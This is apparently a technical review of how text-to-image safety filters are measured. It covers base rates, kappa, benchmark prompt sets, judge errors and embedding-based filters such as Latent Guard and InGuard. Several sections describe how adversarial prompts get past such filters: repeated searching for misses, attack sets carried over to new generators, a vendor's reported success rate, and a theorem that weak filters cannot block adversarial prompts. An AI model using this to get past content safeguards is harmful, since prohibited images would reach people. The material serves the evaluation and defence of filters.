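Kappa treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it changes with the share of unsafe prompts in the test. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, kappa rises to 0.73 if half of the prompts are unsafe. It falls to 0.18 if 1% are unsafe, although raw agreement rises to 93.2%. Kappas from different prompt sets are therefore not comparable. Publishing the four counts is better because readers can calculate the other measures from them.

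The counts also show how precise each rate is. The 20% miss rate comes from only 100 unsafe prompts, so its margin of error is about 8 points. The false-alarm rate comes from 900 prompts and has a margin of less than 2 points.

### When unsafe prompts are rare

In ordinary use, far fewer than one prompt in ten may be unsafe. Let b be the share of prompts that are unsafe, r the share of those that the filter blocks, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are right is

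b r / (b r + (1 − b) f)

If 1% of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, a filter that detects 95% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 8% of harmless ones will block 95 of the 100 unsafe prompts and 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 887 blocks, or about 11%, are right. If half of the prompts were unsafe, 92% of the same filter's blocks would be right.

The filter may still be worth running. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, stopping 95 unsafe prompts justifies up to 1,900 false alarms, and the filter causes only 792. But nearly nine out of ten blocked users have done nothing wrong. With unsafe prompts this rare, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

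These rates resemble those of a real filter. In *InGuard*, the filter built on mE5 caught between 93% and 98% of the requests that gave unsafe images, depending on the generator, and flagged 8% of the prompts whose text was labeled harmless. When harmlessness was judged by the images instead, the filter had the false-alarm rates given earlier, from 35% to 47%. These image-based rates are the relevant ones for disagreement with a generator, but they would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the test set has unusually many prompts with risky wording.

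Wang and colleagues also report "benign disturbance", the share of harmless requests that a complete set of safeguards blocks or alters. They calculate it only from requests where both the prompt and the original image were safe, which excludes every prompt with risky wording that produced a harmless image. A low disturbance rate therefore doesn't imply a low false-alarm rate in the sense used here.

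### A text score and an image score for the same prompts

Lee and colleagues directly compared one model's judgement of a prompt with another model's judgement of the picture. They used the 1,000 Stable Diffusion v1.5 pictures mentioned earlier, one for each prompt. The prompts came from CoProV2, a collection that a language model wrote based on harmful concepts. A language model scored each prompt by answering the same multiple-choice question that the safeguard model answered about its picture.

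The Pearson correlation between the prompt and picture scores, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.75. The Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two scores rank the cases, was 0.79. On average, the pictures scored 0.82 and the prompts 0.73. These figures don't show how often the two verdicts conflict, because two scores can rise and fall together even if one is always above the threshold and the other is often below it.

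The paper's main text describes a test of agreement at a threshold, but its appendix reports a slightly different one, which ranks the prompts by text score and counts how many of the lowest-ranked ones gave a picture that scored 0.05 or less. Those counts are enough to reconstruct a cross-tabulation. Only 44 of the 1,000 pictures scored 0.05 or less, and 29 of them came from the 50 prompts with the lowest text scores. A filter that passed those 50 prompts and blocked the other 950 would have 21 misses and 15 false alarms. The same arithmetic works for the other cut-offs in the appendix.

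| Prompts passed | Misses | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 35 | 96.4% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 5 | 29 | 96.6% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 21 | 15 | 96.4% | 0.60 |
| 100 | 64 | 8 | 92.8% | 0.47 |
| 200 | 159 | 3 | 83.8% | 0.28 |

A filter that blocked all 1,000 prompts would have a raw agreement of 95.6%, so raw agreement is almost uninformative here. It is the same whether the filter passes 10 prompts or 50, but kappa is almost twice as high at 50. Even at the cut-off with the highest kappa, the filter would block 15 of the 44 prompts that gave acceptable pictures, a false-alarm rate of 34%.

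The result may not carry over to filters in use. Every prompt was harmful as text, so the comparison leaves out ordinary requests, where most false alarms would probably occur. Each prompt had a single picture from one old generator. The image judge was also very strict at this limit and rejected 95.6% of the pictures, whereas older detectors flagged about half of the pictures from CoProV2 prompts. With a more lenient judge, a filter that blocked the same 950 prompts would raise far more false alarms. Both scores were also based on the same question, which may have made them more alike than scores from a filter and a judge from different suppliers. Lee and colleagues used the text score only to choose which rewritten prompts to try first, and based the final decision on the image score.

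### Where the test prompts come from

Every rate so far also depends on the prompts in the test. Wang and colleagues built RevGen from pictures. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues) selected prompts that people had written for image and video generators. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) merged older collections, and *Adversarial Nibbler* collected prompts through a public competition.

| Set | Size | Origin of the prompts | Harmless prompts |
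|---|---|---|---|
| RevGen | 10,000 prompts | A model's descriptions of real images | Yes, some close to the limits of the policy |
| T2ISafety | 2,669 test prompts, from 70,000 | Public collections of users' prompts | 236 neutral prompts, for tests of bias |
| Six-CD | 10,844 prompts for nudity and other harm, plus named characters and styles | Four older collections, and templates | Copies with the unwanted concept deleted |
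| Adversarial Nibbler | 1,518 pairs of prompt and image | Entrants looking for safe prompts with harmful results | About half of the prompts, according to the raters |

To build **RevGen**, Wang and colleagues gave a vision-language model pictures from the internet and had it write prompts, in English and Chinese, that would reproduce them. They had too few pictures of copyrighted characters, so they used a language model to insert characters into ordinary prompts. They then grouped the prompts by wording and kept those nearest the centre of each group. At least 2,997 of the 10,000 prompts are harmless by the criteria for prompts, some only narrowly, such as those about an unprotected character from the same film as a protected one. These borderline cases make RevGen the best of the four for measuring false alarms near the limits of a policy. The six grades for sexual content and gore can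 also show whether a filter fails mainly on mild cases. But a model's careful description of a picture may not resemble what a user would type, and keeping the most typical prompts removes unusual ones, on which filters are probably less reliable.

The prompts in T2ISafety have more realistic wording because users wrote them. Li and colleagues took prompts from five public collections, removed near-duplicates and had language models vote on a category for each remaining prompt. For the test set, they aimed for about 300 prompts for each kind of toxic or private content. These quotas make it easier to compare kinds of content, but they remove information about how common each kind is. The labels describe the prompts rather than the resulting images. Across 15 generators, between 17% and 64% of the images from the "toxic" prompts were unsafe, so a filter that blocked all of these prompts could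 still raise many false alarms. The set contains hardly any everyday requests, so it can't be used to measure how a filter treats them.

Six-CD labels prompts by the images they produce. Ren and colleagues generated images from the merged prompt collections and used two detectors to sort the prompts into nudity and other harm. They also generated N images from a prompt with different seeds and called the share that the detector flagged, n/N, the prompt's effectiveness. This share estimates prompt risk. Two subsets, with 991 and 1,539 prompts, contain only prompts that gave an unsafe image in at least four of five attempts.

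*InGuard* wrongly describes all of Six-CD as filtered in this way. If its test used the full set, many of the prompts had never reliably produced unsafe images. The low hit ratios on newer generators would then be weaker evidence that risk measured on one generator does not carry over to another.

Ren and colleagues made the subsets to save computation when testing methods that remove unsafe concepts from a generator. Prompts that seldom produce unsafe images waste computation in those tests, but they are valuable for measuring disagreement because a filter may well block them wrongly. Five images per prompt are also too few to identify prompts that reliably produce unsafe images. A prompt with a 60% chance of producing an unsafe image each time has a 34% chance of producing at least four and so entering the subset.

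Six-CD also has pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name a certain celebrity, character, object or style. If a filter blocks both versions, something other than the name has triggered it. The pairs isolate its effect, but they are an easy test because removing the name usually leaves a prompt that doesn't come close to violating any policy.

Adversarial Nibbler was a 2023 competition in which entrants typed prompts, received up to 12 images for each from five models, and submitted pairs in which the image was harmful. Five professional raters judged every pair, and entrants earned points for each rater who found the prompt safe but the image unsafe. A set like this can uncover kinds of misses that researchers hadn't thought of, but it can't show how common they are, because entrants submitted only failures and could pick from as many as 12 images per prompt. One person also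 submitted more than a third of the pairs. The published figures imply a kappa of about −0.08 between the organisers' text classifiers and the raters' verdicts on the images, but almost any filter would score badly on pairs from a competition that rewards misses.

### Errors of the image judge

Any mistake by the image judge either looks like a filter error in the cross-tabulation or hides a real one. In the worked example, suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of prompts, at random. It then marks as unsafe about 17 of the 840 harmless prompts that the filter passed. The tester counts 36 misses among 116 prompts judged unsafe and reports a miss rate of 31%, when the true rate is 20%. The measured false-alarm rate hardly changes, from 6.7% to 6.8%. If only 1% of the prompts were unsafe, the measured miss rate with the same judge would be 69%.

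A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let the judge flag a share a of unsafe cases and a share c of harmless ones. If it flags a share m of all cases, the true unsafe share is

(m − c) / (a − c)

Here a is 0.98 and c is 0.02. The judge flags 4.23% of the 860 passed prompts. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a true share of 2.33%, or the 20 misses in the original table. The tester has to make the same correction separately for the blocked prompts.

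The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the filter's. That may not hold in *InGuard*, where Qwen3.7-Plus labelled both the prompts and the images. If the model mislabels some kind of scene in both, a filter trained on its prompt labels can learn the same mistake, and the test will count it as agreement. The manual check found over 98% of the image labels correct, which is reassuring, but that figure is an average, and errors are likely more frequent on borderline images.

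Judges also tend to do worse on pictures unlike those their developers worked with. Li and colleagues compared judges by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are unsafe and the share of unsafe images the judge flags. The detector from the *Unsafe Diffusion* study scored 0.94 on that study's own images but 0.50 and 0.18 on two other sets. ImageGuard, which Li and colleagues trained, scored 0.78 on toxic content and 0.88 on private content in their own test, and about 0.7 on three outside sets. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on the outside sets.

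Some of this drop comes from different definitions of "unsafe" rather than from mistakes. One outside set, SMID, contains photographs that people had rated for how moral they seemed, and Li and colleagues counted the lowest-rated ones as unsafe. A judge could recognise every image of a wound or nudity and still score badly on this set. To measure a judge's error rates, an operator should therefore have people label a sample of the generator's images under the operator's own policy.

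In *Adversarial Nibbler*, the organisers' image classifiers differed from the human verdict on nearly 14% of the prompt-image pairs. In most of those cases, 9.9% of all pairs, the classifiers passed an image that the raters considered unsafe. The entrants' images were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

### Disagreement between people

Human verdicts are the usual standard for automatic judges, but people disagree too. *Adversarial Nibbler* checked its 14 raters by mixing in items with known answers. They judged 92% of the images and 82% of the prompts correctly. This gap is another reason to judge images rather than prompts, although the organisers also chose the items and decided on the answers.

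Agreement varied greatly with the type of harm.

| Type of harm in the image | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 119 | 4 |

For sexual images, it makes little difference whether the tester requires one rater or a majority to call an image unsafe. For stereotypes, requiring one rater gives 150 unsafe images and requiring a majority gives 3, so the number of misses depends almost entirely on the rule. The entrants had reported stereotypes in 407 images. The organisers suspect that these judgements depend on personal background, and acknowledge that their raters were probably a less varied group than the entrants.

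Li and colleagues had two people label each image, brought in a third if the first two disagreed, and let the majority decide. This gives a single answer for each image but discards how close the vote was. A tester can instead use the share of raters who call an image unsafe as its unsafety score U(x), so an image that three of five raters call unsafe scores 0.6. The tester can also calculate how often one rater's verdict matches the majority of the others. If the filter's decisions match the image verdicts about that often, the test is too imprecise to show whether a better filter would reduce the disagreement.

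## Why rare disagreements matter when someone searches for them

Miss rates are averages over a set of prompts. They describe what happens when people type what they want and accept the result, but they are a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying until a prohibited image appears, because that person needs only one miss.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let D be the distribution of prompts that people try. The average-case figure is the probability that a prompt is a miss:

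m = P(F(p) = pass and u(p) > τ), with p drawn from D

The worst-case question is whether any possible prompt meets both conditions. A filter can have a tiny m and still fail on this question.

Suppose that 0.1% of the prompts a searcher might try are misses. The probability that n independent tries include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000. With a filter that has a tenth as many misses, the searcher needs 10,000 tries to reach 63%. A better filter therefore makes the search longer, but it ends the search only if no misses are left.

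The searcher also needs the generator to draw the prohibited image. If misses have an average risk of 0.3 and the searcher makes one image per prompt, each try has a 0.03% chance of success, and 1,000 tries have a 26% chance of at least one success. Once the searcher has found a miss with a risk of 0.3, though, ten images from that prompt have a 97% chance of including an unsafe one.

Feedback makes a search faster because each refusal or picture gives the searcher some information about what to try next, so the tries are no longer independent. If each response ruled out half of the remaining candidates, finding one prompt among 1,000 would take ten tries. Real responses are less informative, but guided searches do succeed, and several papers on safeguards use the resulting prompts as tests.

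Operators can limit the number of tries. If the filter blocks 90% of a searcher's prompts, 0.1% are misses, and the service suspends an account after ten blocks, each account has about a 1.1% chance of finding a miss before it is suspended. This assumes the tries are independent, and a searcher with many accounts can still get through. The rule would also suspend some innocent users who repeatedly trigger false alarms.

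For false alarms, the average rate in ordinary traffic is what matters to users. A worst-case measure of this kind isn't needed because few people have a reason to look for false alarms.

### When two programs interpret one message differently

Software security has long had a version of this problem, in which one program checks a message, another acts on it, and the two interpret it differently. Researchers call this difference a parser differential, after the parser, the part of a program that works out a message's structure. An attacker can look for a message that passes the first program's check but has a harmful effect on the second.

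Language-theoretic security studies such problems. *CBCL* (2026), a paper on communication between software agents, traces the field's foundations to work by Sassaman and colleagues, and cites a demonstration by Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman of parser differentials in X.509, the certificate system that browsers use to check a website's identity. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (2013) applies the same reasoning to intrusion detectors, which monitor messages for attacks. It attributes their false positives and false negatives to a mismatch between the kind of formal language a detector can process and the kind an attack uses.

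For simple formal languages, a tester can rule out some disagreements completely. *Certified Splitting* (2026) covers programs that split text into tokens using regular patterns, a restricted type of rule. Its procedure either proves that two sets of rules split every input the same way or returns an input that they split differently.

No comparable procedure is practical for a neural filter and an image generator. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 75 positions, there are about 10³⁵² possible prompts of full length, too many to check one by one. Even if a test of a million prompts found no disagreements, almost all possible prompts would remain untested.

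The comparison with parsers has limits. When two parsers disagree, a written standard usually determines which one is wrong, but there is no standard for what image a sentence should produce. Using the same parser in two programs also removes their disagreement, while using the same text encoder in a filter and a generator would remove only part of theirs, as *No Safe Dose* showed.

### How safeguards held against altered prompts

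Safeguard developers often test with adversarial prompts, which are prompts altered to get past a safeguard or to make a generator produce prohibited images. The results depend heavily on which system the alterations targeted.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard, their filter built on the generator's text encoder. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Latent Guard's AUC was 0.985 on the original prompts and 0.908 on altered ones. The AUC for plain CLIP similarity fell from 0.697 to 0.504, no better than chance.

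AUC measures ranking, so accuracy is more useful for estimating how many prompts pass at a particular threshold. Latent Guard classified 86.8% of prompts correctly when the unsafe ones had their original wording and 82.9% when they were altered. The safe prompts and the threshold were the same in both tests, so the filter must have missed more unsafe prompts when they were altered. If half of the prompts in each test were unsafe, as in the original set, at least 7.8% of the altered prompts passed. Someone picking altered prompts at random would then need at most about 13 tries on average to find one that passed.

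A language model used as a classifier was 86.7% accurate on the altered prompts, better than Latent Guard, but only 74.7% accurate on the originals. The model may have flagged altered prompts because they often look unnatural. If so, its advantage could disappear with alterations that read like ordinary English.

Latent Guard's result is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the alterations targeted the generator's text encoder, not the filter. An opponent who took the filter into account might have found more misses.

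Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method for rewriting risky prompts against four existing kinds of attack. The share of images that their detectors flagged rose from 4% to 5% or 6%, depending on the attack, and was at most 7% for any type of content. These increases are small compared with the share flagged without a safeguard, which was about half.

However, even the starting rate is high for someone who is searching. If each independent try has a 4% chance of producing a flagged image, the searcher will probably get at least one within 17 tries, or within 12 if the chance is 6%. The detectors make mistakes, so some flagged images may be harmless, and getting a harmful one could take more tries.

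### Why fixed test sets understate an opponent who adapts

Old adversarial prompts can still work on new generators. *InGuard* reports the share of images flagged as sexual when five recent open models were given prompts from two older collections. Neither collection was made for these models, and no safeguard was active.

| Generator | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.00% | 11.17% |
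| Qwen-Image-2512 | 44.83% | 2.66% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 60.34% | 25.53% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 52.78% | 1.24% |
| InternVL-U | 44.83% | 4.73% |

Both collections contain prompts tuned against earlier models, so the table measures how well old attacks transfer. The 1.24% for FLUX.2-klein may mean only that these prompts are poorly suited to that generator. On Ring-A-Bell, the same model produced flagged images more than half the time. The differences between generators on Ring-A-Bell are less certain, because four of the five percentages are consistent with a sample of only 58 prompts, which gives each a standard error of six to seven percentage points.

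These figures come from generators without filters, so they don't measure a filter's miss rate, and a filter might block most of the prompts. Adversarial wording also isn't necessary for a high rate of flagged images. On four of the five models, the ordinary descriptions of sexual images in RevGen led to flagged images more often than either collection did.

A fixed test set understates the threat from an adaptive opponent mainly because the developer can study the set before releasing the filter, while the opponent can study the filter after its release. Suppose a new filter blocks 990 of 1,000 old adversarial prompts. The developer can correctly report that only 1% passed, but an opponent who finds the remaining ten can reuse them, share them or start a new search from them. Far more than 1% of that opponent's attempts may then pass until the operator changes the filter.

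Training on the fixed set can widen the gap between a filter's score on that set and its resistance to an opponent, because the filter may learn features of the old attacks, such as odd spelling, that a new attack lacks. Lee and colleagues leave "online attacks" to future work, so their 6% is not an estimate of what someone reacting to their system could achieve.

A more informative test gives independent testers a fixed number of attempts against the complete system and lets them adjust to its responses. The results should include how many attempts they needed and the share that succeeded. These results are only a lower bound on what a more skilled or patient opponent could do.

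White Circle, an AI security vendor, reported in October 2026 that 13% of its attempts got OpenAI's image generators to produce prohibited sexual images, according to the news site Infobae. White Circle has yet to publish its full study, and OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Better testing and training can reduce the number of misses. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument, based on assumptions from cryptography, that no efficient prompt filter can eliminate misses for every language model. The peer-reviewed version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

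Informally, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that:

1. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful outputs.
2. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The second part depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but their security rests on unproven assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's weights, though the filter's developer may send prompts to the model and observe the outputs while training the filter.

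"Distinguish" has a precise meaning here. Let δ be a small number that shrinks as the cryptographic security setting increases. For any sufficiently fast filter,

|P(block | adversarial prompt) − P(block | innocent prompt)| ≤ δ

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts can therefore block at most 1% + δ of the adversarial ones. To block more of them, it would have to block more innocent prompts too. In the formal version, the constructed model also behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so a test on ordinary traffic would probably not reveal the problem.

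"Significantly faster" also has a precise meaning. If the model's running time grows with t, the theorem rules out filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. As a rough illustration, if t is 10¹² steps, t^ε is a million steps when ε is 0.5 and about a sixteenth of t when ε is 0.9. The theorem does not specify a useful value for ε, and it describes growth rather than particular machines. It therefore does not imply that a filter with half or even a hundredth of a generator's computing power must fail.

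Ball and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that filtering needs resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. This is reasonable if an outside body wants a guarantee that covers every possible model, since one counterexample defeats such a guarantee. It does not follow for an operator with one particular generator, because the theorem proves only that some models defeat weak filters. The researchers concede in the 2025 version that the constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but respond that real language models have shown other unexpected, harmful behaviour. That makes the concern less far-fetched, but it doesn't show that any deployed model has the property in the theorem.

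### What the theorem means for image systems

The theorem concerns language models that can perform long calculations on a prompt. The proof does not establish that an ordinary image generator, which learns to turn captions into pictures, could do the same. A service in which a language model reasons about the request before the image is generated is closer to the theorem's setting. Even there, the result would be a warning that the filter could miss prompts, not an estimate of how often it does.

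The filter may also be stronger than the theorem assumes, since an operator could check prompts with a language model much larger than the generator's text encoder. The filter's computation should be compared with that of the whole generator, including its denoising steps, but even then the filter need not be the weaker system. A large filter could still make mistakes for the reasons given earlier.

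Checking the finished image avoids much of the problem. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, but it applies where harm is hard to judge from the output. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Current judges make mistakes on borderline cases of nudity and gore, but these are usually visible in the image, while the harm from the fraudster's friendly portrait is not.

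The 2025 paper extends the argument to filters that modify prompts instead of rejecting them. That result requires a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, that survives every edit the filter may make. It therefore doesn't rule out rewriting in general, and it may not apply to a filter that can replace most of a prompt.

The main theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the generator's internal representations, so it does not apply to filters that use them. Such filters might detect what an external filter cannot, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do in practice.

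## Filters that read the generator's own text embeddings

The simplest filter with access to the generator's internals scores the embedding that the generator's text encoder makes from the prompt. It runs after the text encoder and before the first denoising step, so a blocked prompt uses very little compute.

In a generator with a separate text encoder E, the prompt influences the image only through its embedding E(p). The prompt risk is therefore a function of the embedding alone:

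u(p) = v(E(p))

The function v depends on the rest of the generator and on the image judge. Two prompts with the same embedding have the same risk, even if their wording differs. A filter that takes E(p) as input also works on the text as the generator receives it, after any rewriting, translation or truncation, so it avoids the input mismatches described earlier.

The embedding contains no information about u(p) that a filter with the same text lacks, because the text that enters the encoder also determines the risk. The embedding's only advantage may be that it makes v easier to learn, since the encoder has already given similar vectors to many prompts that lead to similar pictures. The equation also holds only for the whole sequence of vectors, and most of these filters reduce that sequence to a single vector before scoring it.

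### Latent Guard

The first filter of this kind to attract much follow-up work was Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It keeps the idea of a blocklist but compares meanings instead of spellings. For each concept c on the list, such as "murder", it takes four steps:

1. The generator's text encoder turns the prompt and the concept into token vectors.
2. A cross-attention layer computes Q from the concept and K and V from the prompt. In "a man gets murdered", the concept "murder" should give a large weight to "murdered" and little to "man". The weighted sum becomes a vector for the prompt, h_p,c.
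3. A separate small layer turns the concept into a vector, h_c.
4. The filter blocks the prompt if the cosine distance 1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) is below a threshold γ.

The prompt passes only if its distance from every concept is at least γ. The prompt gets a different vector for each concept, because the attention weights depend on the concept. With the original list of 578 concepts, the check adds about a millisecond per prompt. The trained part has 1.3 million parameters, and the text encoder stays unchanged.

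Liu and colleagues trained the layer on their matched sentences, in which a language model had rewritten each unsafe sentence as a safe one. The loss is contrastive, which means that it rewards the layer for placing matching items close together and others far apart. For a concept c with unsafe sentence u, its usual form is

L = −log [exp(s(c, u)) / (exp(s(c, u)) + Σₓ exp(s(c, x)))]

Here s is the cosine similarity multiplied by a scale factor, and x runs over the safe version of u and the other sentences in the batch. Suppose the scale factor is 10, the unsafe sentence u has a similarity of 0.9 to the concept, and its safe version is the only other sentence. If the safe version has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers that similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.002. The two sentences share most of their words, so the layer can lower the loss only by reacting to the part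 that differs.

Training on the safe sentences was essential for recognizing synonyms. Without the safe sentences, the AUC on unsafe sentences with the concept replaced by a synonym fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above guessing. On sentences that contained the listed word itself, it fell only from 0.985 to 0.922. Replacing the cross-attention with a simpler layer barely changed the AUC for synonyms (0.908).

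Liu and colleagues kept 145 of their 723 concepts out of training to test the filter on new ones. For the test, they added these concepts to the filter's list but did not retrain the filter. The table gives the share of sentences each filter classified correctly. Half of the sentences in each test were safe.

| Filter | Training concepts, listed word | Training concepts, synonym | New concepts, listed word | New concepts, synonym |
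|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

The blocklist is more accurate on new concepts when the sentence contains the listed word, at 89.5% to 86.7%. This test favors the blocklist because the language model that wrote the unsafe sentences was told to include the exact word. If the blocklist caught all of those sentences, its errors were all false alarms, which means it flagged 21% of the safe sentences. The same calculation gives 39% for the training concepts, probably because that list is four times as long and produces more accidental matches. On the same assumption, the blocklist caught only about 17% of the unsafe sentences about new concepts when they used synonyms.

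Latent Guard handles new concepts almost as well as those it was trained on, so an operator can extend its concept list without retraining. But its accuracy depends heavily on that list. On prompts from the *Unsafe Diffusion* study, it was 79.4% with all 578 concepts and 60.0% with a random half of them. A safe-or-unsafe classifier that uses the same encoder but needs no list reached 73.7%.

All of these accuracies measure agreement with sentence labels, which poorly predict whether the generated images are unsafe. When the researchers generated images from the unsafe sentences with Stable Diffusion 1.5, older detectors flagged only 23.2% of the images. Liu and colleagues note that these detectors may work less well on synthetic images, but many of the "unsafe" sentences probably pose much less risk than their label suggests.

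Latent Guard also reduced the share of generated images that were flagged, from 47.1% to 2.9% on the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts and from 36.5% to 6.6% on I2P. With the language model as the filter, 13.8% of images were still flagged on the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts. However, this measure counts a blocked prompt as a safe blank image, so a filter that blocked every prompt would score 0%.

### Later designs

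In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector can reflect only the text up to that token, so the end-of-text marker is the first position whose vector can reflect the whole prompt. *SafeGuider* passes that 768-entry vector to a three-layer network that returns a safety score. If the score is above 0.5, the system lets the prompt through. Otherwise, it tries to alter the request instead of refusing it.

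The case for the end marker rests partly on the distances measured between groups of vectors. The group of harmless prompts was 0.496 from the group with substituted words and 0.993 from the group with injected symbols. But the 9,275 harmless prompts were captions from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, while the 10,585 unsafe ones came from two collections of attacks. A network can therefore separate them partly by style, because captions are short, plain descriptions of photographs and attack prompts often aren't.

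*Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable evidence about the final vectors. Its harmless and unsafe prompts overlapped heavily in a two-dimensional projection of CLIP's pooled embeddings. CLIP's pooled vector normally comes from the end marker, so this paper and *SafeGuider* probably examined much the same vector with different prompts. The overlap suggests that the clear clusters in *SafeGuider* are partly due to the choice of prompts, though overlap in two dimensions doesn't prove that a classifier would fail in 768.

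Their own filter, HiddenGuard (AEIOU in an earlier version), works on the encoder's attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that combine information from different tokens. For each head, the researchers computed the direction that best separates unsafe from harmless prompts:

w = S⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

Each μ is the head's average output for one group, and S measures how widely the outputs spread within the groups. A new prompt's score for a head is the length of its output along w. The filter averages these scores over all heads, of which the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 144 (12 layers with 12 heads each). It combines the heads because some respond mainly to one kind of content, such as violence or hate.

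HiddenGuard caught 96.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 0.85% of harmless ones in its developers' test. It adds 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues drew its 5,000 training prompts at random from the same collections as the test prompts, an advantage the other filters in the comparison did not have.

According to *SafeGuider*, GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the embedding back into ordinary text, which can reveal a harmful meaning behind an innocuous-looking prompt. In principle, a moderator could then check this text like any other and show a user or reviewer what triggered the block. But GuardT2I is slow, taking 352 milliseconds per prompt in the HiddenGuard test, about 550 times as long as HiddenGuard.

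The most recent of these filters, the prompt classifier in *InGuard*, averages the token vectors and grades prompts for sexual content, gore and protected characters. It is the only one here built for the large encoders of 2025 and 2026. *InGuard* compares it with an external filter based on mE5, using the same 10,000 prompts.

| Filter | Encoder | Correct grade, sexual content | Correct grade, gore | False alarms by prompt label |
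|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | mE5 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 8.0% |
| Z-Image-Turbo's own | Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512's own | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 5.0% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1's own | Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ByT5 | 93.6% | 95.6% | 4.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein's own | Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U's own | InternVL3.5 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 3.8% |

With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.3 points, so the advantage over mE5 is real.

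### Sharing the encoder or using a larger one

*InGuard* gives two reasons for this advantage: external filters are weaker because they are separate from the generator, and the generator's text encoder benefits from the "representation capacity of the large encoder". The second reason could hold without the first. mE5 has 278 million parameters, while the generators' encoders have billions, so a filter built on one of those encoders might do better whether or not a generator used the same one.

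The accuracies in the table can't be evidence for sharing text embeddings, because they don't depend on the generator's image network. Qwen3.7-Plus assigned the correct grades from the text of each prompt, so the grades are the same for every generator. If someone removed the image network from Z-Image-Turbo and kept only Qwen3-4B, the filter would still score 93.0%.

Any benefit from sharing the generator's text embeddings would have to appear in how well the filter's decisions match the generated images. The appendix of *InGuard* also reports that comparison. Here, misses are the share of prompts with unsafe images that the filter did not flag, and false alarms are the share of prompts with safe images that it flagged.

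| Generator | Misses, mE5 | Misses, own encoder | False alarms, mE5 | False alarms, own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 2.5% | 1.2% | 39.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 6.6% | 4.9% | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5.2% | 2.3% | 47.1% | 46.8% |
| InternVL-U | 5.9% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

The filter that reads the generator's own encoder misses less in every case, and about half as much for Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.2-klein. The false alarm rate hardly changes unless the prompt labels define what counts as harmless, in which case it falls from 8.0% to between 3.8% and 6.6%.

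The labels explain most of this. If no prompt belongs to more than one risk category, 7,003 of the 10,000 prompts have a risky label. Only 4,328 prompts produced an unsafe image on FLUX.2-klein. A filter that reproduced every label perfectly would therefore flag at least 2,675 of the 5,672 prompts with safe images, or 47%, almost exactly the share that both filters flag. A better encoder helps the classifier predict the labels, but the classifier can't learn from them what FLUX.2-klein leaves out of its images.

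Encoder size is the most obvious explanation for the gain on labels, since Qwen3-8B beats the smaller Qwen3-4B on both kinds of content in the first table. The trained part of the filter is also larger, at 6 to 16 million parameters against 4 million for mE5, which could contribute to the gain. A Qwen model also wrote the labels, and all five encoders are Qwen models or contain one, so the filters may more easily reproduce that model's labelling patterns.

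HiddenGuard's results complicate the argument from size. Its accuracy was 98.5% with the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion, 98.0% with a larger CLIP model and 98.1% with the even larger T5-XXL. The test may have been too easy to show a difference, since all three scores are close to the maximum.

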